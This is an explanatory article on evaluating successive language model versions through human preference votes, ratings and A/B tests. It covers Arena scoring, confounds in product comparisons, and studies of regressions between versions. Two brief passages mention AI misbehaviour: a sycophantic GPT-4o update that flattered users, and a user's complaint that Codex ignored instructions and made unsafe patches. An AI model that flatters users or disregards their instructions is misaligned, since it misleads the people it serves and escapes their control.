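# Comparing language model versions by human preference: why the ratings mislead and how evaluators go wrong

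## What it means to compare two versions by human preference

A chatbot produces its answers with a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. Developers often retrain or replace these models, and each time they use a version comparison to test whether the new model answers better than the old one. These tests often rely on people, who choose between answers from the two versions, give the answers marks, or just use the product while the developer counts what they do.

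A model version, in the narrow sense, is one frozen set of those numbers. Developers often give it a dated name, such as gpt-4-0314 for OpenAI's GPT-4 of mid-March 2023 and gpt-4-0613 for its June successor. To update a product, developers may train the old model further, replace it with a different one, or keep it and change its setup, such as its standing instructions or the amount of computing it may use before answering. The product's name can stay the same in each case. OpenAI's GPT-4 service switched automatically from the March version to the June one on 27 June 2023, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a progress post by LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the voting site of that name. Some users thought the newer model was worse in certain areas. If they were right, the update caused a regression, which is a loss of quality from one version to the next. A regression can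 show up on average or only on particular prompts (the requests that users type).

### Why ask people at all

A program can mark a multiplication or test whether a piece of code works, but there is no answer key for a condolence letter or a plan for a week in Lisbon. In *Chatbot Arena*, the post that launched the voting site, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) explain that they collected votes because it is very hard to write a program that grades answers to open-ended requests. Evaluators can seldom judge such answers by their real-world outcomes either. In *JudgmentBench*, a study of legal work, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law favours its side.

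Users' satisfaction also matters in itself. In *Chatbot Arena*, which presents the site's methods and results, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues call it "the ultimate end-to-end metric". That seems about right for a birthday poem, since there is little else to measure, but it is plainly too strong for a question about a drug dose, because a wrong answer can still satisfy the user.

### Four ways to collect judgements

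In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. The rater doesn't need a fixed idea of what a good answer looks like. However, the result doesn't measure how good either answer is, so a version can win every comparison and still be bad.

With 1-to-5 ratings, a rater marks each answer on its own, which gives an absolute score that a developer could in principle compare with last year's. In practice, raters' standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 blind votes between models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs that the public judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among the votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Raters judge answers against a standard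 in their heads both when they vote "both are bad" and when they give a 1-to-5 rating, so there is no obvious reason why numerical marks would not drift too.

Yang and colleagues compared pairwise choices with scoring more directly. They had practising lawyers judge work that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had produced for 30 legal tasks at three deliberately different levels of quality. Pairwise choices had a mean rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.150 for scores, which took more than twice as long to collect. The lawyers scored the work against detailed, task-specific checklists rather than on a 1-to-5 scale. The result favours pairwise comparison, but because the quality differences were deliberate, it does not show that raters can separate two versions of nearly equal quality.

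Ordinary users give a thumbs up or down inside the product. These ratings cost little to collect, and they concern real requests. But users click only when they feel moved to, so the ratings over-represent people who were delighted or annoyed. A change that irritates a small, vocal group can raise the number of thumbs down even if nobody else notices it. A click also doesn't include the user's reason, so a thumbs down may mean that the answer was false, that it was slow, or that the model refused.

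In an A/B test, the developer gives the new version to a random share of users without telling them and leaves the rest on the old one. It then compares the groups on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, how often people rephrase a question, and how many come back the next week. Because chance decides who gets which version, a difference too large to be luck must come from the update. An A/B test can also detect effects that take days to appear, which a single vote on a pair of answers cannot. But nobody sees both answers, and behaviour is hard to interpret, since someone who leaves after one reply may have found what they needed or may have given up.

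### How Arena works

The largest public source of pairwise comparisons is Arena, a website that opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later went by LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models to answer it and shows their answers side by side without the models' names. In the period that Chen and colleagues studied, the visitor had four buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, tie, or both are bad. The names appear after the vote. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count towards the rankings.

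On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) held 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. The site runs separate boards for web development, search, images, video and other uses. It is best known for its public ranking, but developers also submit unreleased models under codenames, and Arena's *How It Works* states that the company passes some of the visitors' feedback on to them. Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to these developers and to other businesses. LMArena has claimed that votes already influence how developers train models and which ones they release. This is the company's own account of its importance, but developers' heavy use of the site makes it believable. The ranking's importance also gives developers a motive to try many variants and publish the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice.

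### Win rate and the treatment of ties

The simplest summary of a set of pairwise comparisons is the win rate, the share of non-tied comparisons that a version wins. Suppose raters make 1,000 comparisons. The new version wins 330, the old one wins 270, and 400 are ties. The new version's win rate is 330 out of 600, or 55%.

Other conventions give different numbers from the same votes. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, which here gives 530 out of 1,000, or 53%. Scale AI's *Methodology*, which describes rankings the data company builds from paid evaluators' judgements, also scores a tie as 0.5. A careless summary might report that the new version "won 33% of the time", which sounds like a defeat. All of these figures are correct, but readers can't interpret them without knowing how ties were counted. Counting a tie as half a win pulls the result closer to 50% as the number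 of ties grows, and two similar versions are likely to tie often.

### From votes to scores

With two versions and nothing else, the win rate is enough. A leaderboard with hundreds of models needs more, because a model that has faced only weak opponents will have a flattering win rate, as Singh and colleagues note. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every language model i a single score θi and assumes that

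P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θi − θj))).

When the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as i's score increases relative to the other. A computer then searches for the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to every score leaves every prediction unchanged.

The method can compare two versions that have rarely been matched directly by using the opponents they share. It assumes that each model stays the same over the whole period. Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system, which gives recent games more weight because chess players improve and decline. When LMSYS moved to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, it stopped pooling votes for "GPT-4" and listed the March and June versions separately, since a single entry would have mixed two models. The method also assumes that one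 number can describe a model's quality. If a version gets better at code and worse at writing letters, its rating averages the two changes and hides the regression.

Arena does not publish θ directly. It stretches the scores to look like chess ratings, so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

A difference of 1 in θ is therefore about 174 points. Some published descriptions imply a different conversion. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula with the natural base e and then multiplies the scores by 400, as does a methods post by Arena. Taken literally, this would mean that a given gap in points represents less than half as large a difference in θ. The Arena code is a better guide than these descriptions. As reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and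 the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024), it uses the constants 400 and 10, and Zheng and colleagues also specified base 10 at the launch.

| Gap in points | Expected result for the higher model (base 10) | Same gap misread with base e |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| 17 | 52.4% | 51.1% |
| 38 | 55.4% | 52.4% |
| 100 | 64.0% | 56.2% |

The fit counts a tie as half a win for each model, so these percentages do too. Counted this way, a 17-point gap means the higher-rated model wins between 52 and 53 of every 100 comparisons. If 30% of votes are ties, it wins about 53.5% of the votes that name a winner, which is still a slight preference.

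### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A version comparison can have either property without the other.

Suppose a developer wants to know which version gives more accurate medical information and asks forty office workers to compare answers. The new version writes longer answers, with headings and a confident opening. Thirty-six of them prefer it, and when the group repeats the comparison a week later, the verdicts are nearly the same, so the test is highly reliable. But it is not a valid test of accuracy, because none of the forty can check a drug dose, and the new version gets more doses wrong. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that raters can agree with one another because they all respond to surface cues that are only loosely related to quality.

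Now suppose physicians judge the responses and check every dose, but have time for only twelve prompts a day. On Monday the new version wins seven to five. On Tuesday, with twelve fresh prompts, it loses five to seven. The physicians are judging the right thing, but the result still varies too much from day to day to act on.

More prompts would settle the physicians' result, but adding more office workers would only make a wrong result look more certain. A very large number of votes therefore doesn't prove that a comparison has found the better version.

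### Why successive versions are the hard case

Almost any method can tell a strong model from a weak one, but successive versions of the same product are often close. On the November 2026 leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor 5.2 had the same score, 1,502. Claude Opus 4.7, at its "high" setting, was 2 points below Opus 4.6, which is equivalent to winning 497 of every thousand votes between them. A later release can also score lower. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking report from a Chinese technology site, put Opus 4.8 at 1,482 in mid-November, roughly 20 points below both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Raters disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgments, which can easily hide gaps as small as 2 points.

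The cause of a larger gap can also be unclear. When LMSYS rated two GPT-4 versions separately, the older March version scored 1,201 and the newer one 1,152, which implies a win rate of about 57% for the older model. LMSYS offered three possible explanations. Visitors might have preferred the March version. The visitors and their prompts might have changed over the summer, after the site had retired it. Or the March version might have benefited from never facing the models that joined later. To find out, LMSYS put the March version back online, where it could face the newer one directly. It was still doing well after 1,000 new votes, which is evidence against its score being due only to the earlier visitors. The result does not show why people preferred it, or whether its answers were more often correct.

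The other half of the difficulty is style. An update that barely changes what a model knows can change the length, layout and tone of nearly every answer, and raters see these changes together with the content. Suppose that on 2 prompts in 100 the new version is right where the old one was wrong, and it wins both. On the other 98, the content is equally good. If the style had stayed the same, those 98 would split evenly and the new version would win 51% overall. If raters slightly dislike the new style and it wins only 45% of the 98, its total falls to 46.1%. The more accurate version then loses, and collecting more votes of the same kind would only make that result more certain.

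## Deciding what is being compared, and what user complaints can show

Most people use a model through an app, which adds a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer that users normally don't see), the earlier messages of the conversation and sometimes stored facts about the user. The app may let the model search the web or run code. It also sets the reasoning effort, which is how much the model works through a problem before it answers. The request then goes to one of many servers, where more software turns the model's probabilities into text. Someone who says the new version is worse is judging all of this together.

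Users usually can't tell which part has changed. In a post on OpenAI's community forum titled *Codex has recently started ignoring instructions and making unsafe patches*, one user complained that GPT-5.4 had suddenly become hard to control in Codex, the company's coding agent. Switching to GPT-5.5 solved the problem, but the user said they didn't know whether the cause was a regression, a routing issue or some other change in behaviour.

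Sometimes the model that answers is not the one the user picked. On 1 July 2026 Anthropic relaunched Claude Fable 5 with a new classifier that screens requests and might flag harmless ones by mistake, as Montti (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. Within days users complained that Fable 5 had become weaker and that the product kept handing their requests to Opus 4.8, according to IT之家's *曝Claude Fable 5重上架版降智，严苛AI护栏致频繁回退Opus 4.8* (2026). If they were right about the hand-offs, some of them may have been blaming Fable 5 for answers that Opus 4.8 wrote.

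Reasoning effort is just as easy to overlook. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, quotes Anthropic's advice that too much effort "can degrade answer quality", because the model keeps deliberating after the evidence has run out, while too little makes it stop early. Saxton also ran one model eighteen times on a coding task and a set of maths problems. Low, medium and high effort all earned full marks and differed only in time, with high effort taking about 50% longer than low on the coding task. An evaluator who tests two versions on easy prompts could therefore notice a difference in effort only as a difference in speed.

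Even "degraded performance" can mean an unusual number of errors on requests rather than worse answers, as it did when Anthropic posted *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) on its status page on 27 November. A burst of complaints is worth checking against such a log before comparing any answers.

To blame or credit the model for a difference, an evaluator has to hold the rest equal:

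- the system prompt, word for word, including any limits on length or tone
- the reasoning effort, and the sampling settings that control how random the wording is
- the conversation history, any stored memories, and the way the app shortens long conversations
- the tools, with the same permissions
- the safety filters, and any rule that passes a request to another model
- the app version, the hosting platform and, where possible, the hardware
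- the prompts, the raters and the dates

A company deciding whether to release an update can let many of these differ, since its customers will get all the changes together. But it should then present the result as a comparison of two products, not two models.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A programmer describes a task, and the model reads files, edits them and runs commands over many turns. In early March 2026 Anthropic began investigating reports that Claude Code had got worse. On 23 April it published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which explained that three separate changes to the product had each made it somewhat worse.

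| Change | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| New length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes worked for so long at high effort that the app seemed frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, and after more complaints the company restored the old default. Anthropic had seen the loss of quality in its tests but misjudged how much users would mind.

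The deletion bug affected sessions that users resumed after more than an hour. Claude Code was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, to save time, but it kept clearing it at every later turn. The model therefore had less and less record of why it had acted as it did. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tool. The bug also made the servers reprocess text they would otherwise have cached, and Anthropic believes this is why some people reached their usage limits early.

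Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, and it arrived with a new line in the system prompt that set limits of 25 words for text between tool calls and 100 words for final responses, unless the task needed more detail. Combined with other prompt changes, this line made the model's code worse.

The dates help explain why the complaints were confusing. A programmer who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing before 16 April. One who accepted the default and left a session idle over a long lunch on 30 March got both the lower effort and the deletion bug. Between 10 and 16 April, none of the three changes affected anyone with an up-to-date copy. Anthropic says that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and that it had trouble telling the early reports from normal variation in user feedback. That is easy to believe,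 because a popular product attracts complaints even when nothing has changed.

Anthropic's staff used Claude Code too, but at first neither their use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems. An unrelated experiment that ran only on internal servers made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the app displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public build. The bug also occurred only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour, so a test that ran straight through would never trigger it. It got past human and automated code reviews, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

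Anthropic tested the length limits internally for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it ran. It ran a broader set only after users complained, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limits. It doesn't say how many evaluations it ran, and anyone who runs enough of them will find a drop somewhere by chance, although the same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. If 3% means three more failed tasks in every hundred, a programmer who sets ten tasks a day would see about one extra failure every three days, which few people would notice.

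The users were right that something had got worse, which the company's own tests missed for weeks, but those who concluded that Anthropic had weakened the model were wrong. Requests that other companies' programs sent directly to the models through Anthropic's API were unaffected. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company has an interest in clearing its models, but anyone who had sent Opus 4.6 the same coding prompts through the API in February and again in April could have checked it.

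Changing the settings back did not give every version the same default effort. By 23 April the default was "xhigh" for Opus 4.7 and "high" for every other model, so a user who switched from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 without touching the settings was comparing different effort levels as well as different models.

### Faults in the servers

In the summer of 2025, a good result on an API test would not have shown that the product was working properly, because the faults lay in Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes a routing error that sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server from 5 August. A routine load-balancing change then raised this to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Two other bugs interfered with how the software picked each next word, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into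 English answers. Users whose requests went to a wrong server tended to stay on it, so some had a bad week while others saw no problem. The routing error affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud, so two people who disagreed about Sonnet 4's quality could both have been right if they used different platforms. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

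A company can also investigate complaints thoroughly and find no main cause. After weeks of complaints about Codex, OpenAI's engineers audited the whole system, and Tibo and the Codex team (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that they had found no single large cause of a steady decline. They did find smaller problems, including older hardware that gave slightly worse results and a bug that made answers switch language in mid-sentence, which had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside developer, describes another bug that the investigation missed. Because of this bug, programs that Codex started ran with different settings from those on the user's own machine and fell back to other behaviour without an error message. The bug shipped on 1 October 2025, and Fitch reported its cause on 8 January 2026. When a developer investigates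 complaints and finds nothing, the complaints become less credible, but they may still be right.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

Evaluators can also test the model directly, find a large change and misread it. This happened in the summer of 2023 with the March and June versions of GPT-4, which LMSYS rated separately. Many users were already convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse, and OpenAI had denied degrading it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then compared the two versions by sending both the same questions through the API, with the default system prompt and little randomness. The June version did much worse at recognising prime numbers and at producing code that ran. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse, as they had believed.

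Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the test could not support this reading. All 500 numbers in the maths test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero. When they tried 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". They concluded that neither version could do the task and that the update had only changed which answer the model tended to guess. The coding result arose because the June version wrapped its code in marks that tell a chat window how to display it, and the automatic checker accepted only bare code.

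Chen, Zaharia and Zou released a revised study in October with a mixed set of 1,000 numbers and some new tests. GPT-4's results were as follows.

| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers in an interval | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Code accepted exactly as sent | 52% | 10% |
| Code accepted after removing the extra text | 52% | 70% |
| US medical exam questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |

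The new prime test is fairer, but it doesn't settle the argument. The researchers drew the composite numbers at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those are even or end in 5. A crude rule that calls these composite and everything else prime would score about 84%, the same as the March version, though this doesn't prove that GPT-4 was using such a rule. Chen, Zaharia and Zou inspected eight of its step-by-step answers and thought the logic mostly sound. But one answer that they print as an example of correct reasoning lists the possible factors of 19,997 and concludes that none of them divides it, without showing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this omission.

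The results on happy numbers are better evidence of a real loss. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1 (13 is happy, because 1 + 9 = 10 and 1 + 0 = 1). When the prompt asked the March version to reason step by step, its accuracy rose from 27.0% to 83.6%, which is hard to explain by guessing. The June version mostly did not follow the instruction. Its answers averaged 10 characters, against more than 2,000 in March, and the instruction raised its accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points.

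Narayanan and Kapoor would call this a change in behaviour rather than capability. Capability is what a model can do with the right prompt, and behaviour is what it does with the prompt it gets. Models acquire their capabilities in pre-training, the first stage of training, which is so expensive that developers don't repeat it for an update. Instead, developers regularly adjust behaviour by fine-tuning, which is cheaper. The distinction is sound, and the code results illustrate it. The number of correct programs rose from 26 to 35, out of only 50 problems, while the share of usable output fell sharply. But to show that the June version could still count happy numbers, someone would have had to find a prompt that made it do so, and Narayanan and Kapoor's reply predates that test. Their argument also assumes an update to the same pre-trained model, and a successor built on a different one may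 lack an ability entirely.

The difference between a lost ability and a changed behavior hardly matters to a user whose prompt has stopped working, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but it matters a great deal for fixing the problem. A line of code can strip formatting marks from an answer, but if the model has lost an ability, rewording the prompt won't restore it.

The study also ran each version twice to separate changes in the model from randomness. GPT-3.5 answered 27% of opinion questions differently in June than in March. Between two runs of the same version, 2.8% of answers differed for March and 7.0% for June, so most of the 27% came from the update. Without repeat runs, an evaluator doesn't know how much difference to expect from chance.

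### Why complaints are a biased sample

In the autumn of 2026, Google faced much the same suspicion as OpenAI had three years earlier. Users on Reddit said its Gemini chatbot was getting "dumber", and the technology site Android Authority asked its readers whether they felt it had got worse in recent months. Of the more than 1,200 who voted, over 60% said it had, just under 20% said it hadn't and 14.6% weren't sure (Walker, 2026, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*).

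The poll shows that many of the site's readers are unhappy with Gemini, but it provides very little evidence about whether Gemini's answers changed. Readers chose whether to vote, the site had already run a discussion thread about the supposed decline, and the question mentioned only a decline. Google also uses Gemini in many different products, so two voters may have had different systems in mind. One commenter estimated that answers had become less comprehensive "by a factor of about five" and blamed a cut in computing, which users can't observe. The readers may still be right, since the people who complained about Claude Code were right and often had no better evidence.

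Self-selection alone can produce a result like this. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users, and an update makes it worse for 5,000, better for 5,000 and no different for the rest. One in ten of the disappointed users answers a poll, compared with one in a hundred of the pleased users and one in two hundred of the rest. The poll gets 500 votes for "worse", 50 for "better" and 450 for "no change". Half of the voters report a decline, although the update helped as many users as it hurt.

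People who complain also know which version they are using. If the developer promised a great leap, a modest improvement can feel like a failure, and a rumour that the developer is saving on computing leads people to look for signs of it. Such a rumour was circulating in 2023, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought it partly explained why the ChatGPT study drew so much attention. Willison (2023), a software developer, thought it more likely that people were noticing more of GPT-4's flaws because the novelty had worn off. Later evidence from Arena makes this plausible, since voters there increasingly rejected both answers even when the models had not changed.

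Users' habits also count against a new version. Someone who has spent months rewording prompts until the old version handled them has, in effect, built a test that the old version passes, so the new one can only match it or do worse. "You'll begin to trust a certain kind of behavior," the computer scientist Vishal Misra said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, "and then the behavior changes without you knowing." Attachment to the old version was also part of the backlash when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025.

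This kind of complaint can be reasonable. Mun logadan (2026), in *Why does Opus 5 feel worse to work with?*, accepts that Claude Opus 5 is more capable than Opus 4.7 and 4.8 but finds it a worse colleague, because it makes assumptions when an instruction is unclear, whereas the older models stop to ask. A benchmark of self-contained tasks would miss this. But users don't complain about defects they enjoy, and those who tried OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release in April 2025 seemed to like it.

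Complaints are most useful as leads. A good one includes the prompt, the settings and the bad answer, so that someone else can run the same request several times on both versions. If the new version keeps failing where the old one succeeds, it has regressed on that prompt, no matter how biased the person who reported it was. Anthropic said reports like these made its April fixes possible, and OpenAI rebuilt its feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad Codex session to the exact hardware that served it. But even a thousand such reports wouldn't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many similar requests went well. On the medical exam questions from 2023, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, some for the better. Users who relied on the answers that got worse had good reason to complain, but could still have been badly wrong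 about the average change.

### Ratings collected months apart

Developers sometimes try to avoid these problems by comparing routine ratings from before and after an update, but other changes over the same period can also affect those ratings. Suppose that 80% of the old version's ratings in March were thumbs up, compared with 77% of the new version's in June. Suppose also that a random group of users stayed on the old version, and that only 75% of their June ratings were thumbs up. The new version would then be two points better than the old one, and the three-point drop since March would come from something else that changed in the spring.

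Over three months, raters' standards can rise, as the Arena votes suggest, and the users and their requests can change too. In the Codex investigation, Tibo and colleagues found that more people were using the agent, that they were connecting it to more outside tools, and that a growing share of sessions ran long enough for Codex to summarise the conversation and start afresh from the summary. Their tests confirmed that accuracy falls as these summaries pile up within a session. An unchanged model could therefore have given worse results in October than in August. Statistical adjustment can correct for differences that the developer has recorded, such as session length, but not for a change in users' mood.

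### Choosing the comparison

Testing both versions at the same time, through an A/B test or side-by-side votes, solves most of this. But the old version must still be running, which an outsider can't count on. In 2023 OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months. An evaluator who expects to need the old version later can save its answers to a fixed set of prompts and have raters compare them side by side with the new version's answers. Raters then judge both sets at the same time, even though the answers were produced in different months. This works for single replies but much less well for an agent or a long conversation, where each user's next message depends on the last answer.

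Whether to tell people which version they are using depends on the purpose of the test. A blinded test, in which they don't know, is the right way to find out whether the answers are better. A labelled test also measures reputation, expectation and attachment to the old name, so it is a poor test of the answers but quite a good forecast of how customers will react on launch day.

The remaining choice is whether to test through the API or the product. The API lets an evaluator name a dated version and fix the settings, so it is better for testing the model, as long as the servers behind it are working properly. Testing the product is the only way to see what users get. Even when the evaluator controls the settings, keeping them identical is not always fair. Anthropic tunes Claude Code for each new model before release, so a system prompt written for the old model can handicap the new one,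 and "high" effort may not use the same amount of computing in both.

A developer can separate the effects of the model and the system prompt by testing all four combinations of the old and new versions. If both models do worse with the new prompt, as Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did in Anthropic's evaluation, the prompt is the cause. If the new model does worse than the old one with either prompt, the model is the more likely cause. If the new model does worse than the old one only with the old prompt, rewriting the prompt may be enough to fix the problem.

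## Choosing the prompts

Even with everything else about a version comparison fixed, the choice of prompts can decide which version wins. Suppose a new version wins 60% of comparisons on casual chat and 42% on coding. If p is the share of chat in the prompt mix, then

overall win rate = 60% × p + 42% × (1 − p).

The new version scores 54.6% on a test with 70% chat prompts and 47.4% on a test with 30%. Both tests are accurate, but they favor different versions because the formula crosses 50% at about 44% chat.

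Ties can shift the mix of prompts without anyone noticing. The win rate excludes ties, so p is the share of chat among comparisons that produced a winner. With equal numbers of chat and coding prompts, an evaluator would expect the new version to win 51%. But if raters declare a tie on 40% of the chat prompts and only 10% of the coding prompts, chat makes up just 40% of the remaining comparisons, and the new version loses with a win rate of 49.2%. An evaluator can avoid this by calculating a win rate for each category and combining them with fixed weights.

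The choice of prompts can have a large effect on public leaderboards. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that changing the prompt mix alone moved models up by as many as 15 places. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming. The ranking for home maintenance was close to the overall ranking (a rank correlation above 0.93), but the correlation for data processing was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. Some of these differences will be noise, since each category has far fewer votes than the whole. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calculated margins of error for ten models from the same collection of votes. Grok 4 clearly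 stood out on prompts tagged as specific, but many of the other differences in rank were too small to distinguish from chance.

### Weighting by usage or by importance

A developer can weight each category by real usage, so that the result estimates how often a typical user would prefer the new version's answer. It must first decide what to count, because if it counts requests, a programmer who sends 200 a day has as much influence as 200 people who send one each. The right weights can also change as the customer base changes. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 580,000 real prompts and 100,000 side-by-side comparisons, and found that people's professions affected what they asked and which models they preferred.

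Weighting by importance gives more influence to requests where a bad answer does more harm. Questions about drug doses might make up 1% of traffic and get 20% of the weight. The 20% can't be measured from logs, because it depends on how much the developer thinks a wrong dose matters compared with a dull birthday poem. The developer should therefore set the weights before seeing any results. In the chat and coding example, someone who set them afterwards could get either verdict by picking a weight above or below 44%.

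Whatever weights the categories get, the report should give the result for each one, so that a reader who only writes code can ignore the chat results. Jung and colleagues built a tool that does this for Arena's data. Users pick the categories they care about, set the weights and see how the ranking changes.

Narrow categories have too few votes, though. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that SQL database queries made up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts. They estimated that a stable SQL ranking would need 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL, and hence around a million votes in total. They instead trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict every model's Bradley–Terry score on a given prompt. In January 2025 they used these predictions to send each prompt to the model most likely to win, and the combined system reached the top of Arena, 25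 points above the previous leader. The method clearly detects real differences between prompts, but it can't replace a fresh test of a newly released version, which has no votes to learn from.

### How a better average can hide losses

A category average can rise while many individual answers get worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured this on questions with known answers. They call it a negative flip when the old version answers a question correctly and the new one gets it wrong. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Their negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong.

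Sheng and Lu tested five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 25–29% |
| GPQA (multiple choice, science) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29–47% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 3–24% |
| MATH (harder maths) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5–55% |
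| HumanEval (code) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10–25% |
| MBPP (code) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10–14% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of update and benchmark, but every one of them also lost some correct answers. The worst was Mistral's update from v0.2 to v0.3 on MATH, which lost 248 of 449 correct answers even though overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points. Sheng and Lu treated a sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a boundary case because the new model was much stronger and the old one had few correct answers to lose.

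These rates probably overstate the damage. Each version answered each question only once, and a model that guessed right by luck will often guess wrong next time. This matters most on GPQA, where the models scored not far above the 25% expected from blind guessing. But luck doesn't explain all the losses. On multiple-choice questions, the losses were concentrated where the old version had been unsure, but this pattern was much weaker on maths and code. The models were also small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

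In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) accounted for luck by collecting ten answers to each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions and counting only changes larger than the variation between repeated answers. From Llama 3 to 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but 10.3% of the questions got reliably worse (a count elsewhere in the paper implies 13.5%). From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but 12.7% got worse. Losses outnumbered gains in physics for Llama and in law for Qwen. The Qwen figure needs caution because randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many losses.

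Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, found regressions in larger commercial models too. The models graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3. A regression meant that the older version matched the human assessors' grade exactly and the newer one did not. With a simple grading prompt, the regression rate was 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8, 5.7% from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5, and 28.0% from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. The newer Flash Lite version still matched the assessors more often overall. When the GPT models instead graded each passage against a list of questions, their rate fell to 11.5%, so the regression rate depends on the instructions as well as the models.

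Yu and colleagues describe these rates as shares of the older version's correct grades, but their accuracy figures fit only if the rates are shares of all the passages graded. If so, GPT-5 Mini misgraded nearly half of the passages that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly, and the rates can't be compared with Sheng and Lu's, which count only the old version's correct answers.

Both studies score answers against a key, which a preference test doesn't have. If the new version wins 55% of comparisons and loses the other 45%, its regression rate is not 45%, because two identical versions would each lose half the time with no regressions. To show by preference that answers to a particular prompt have got worse, an evaluator needs the new version to keep losing on that prompt, with fresh answers and several raters.

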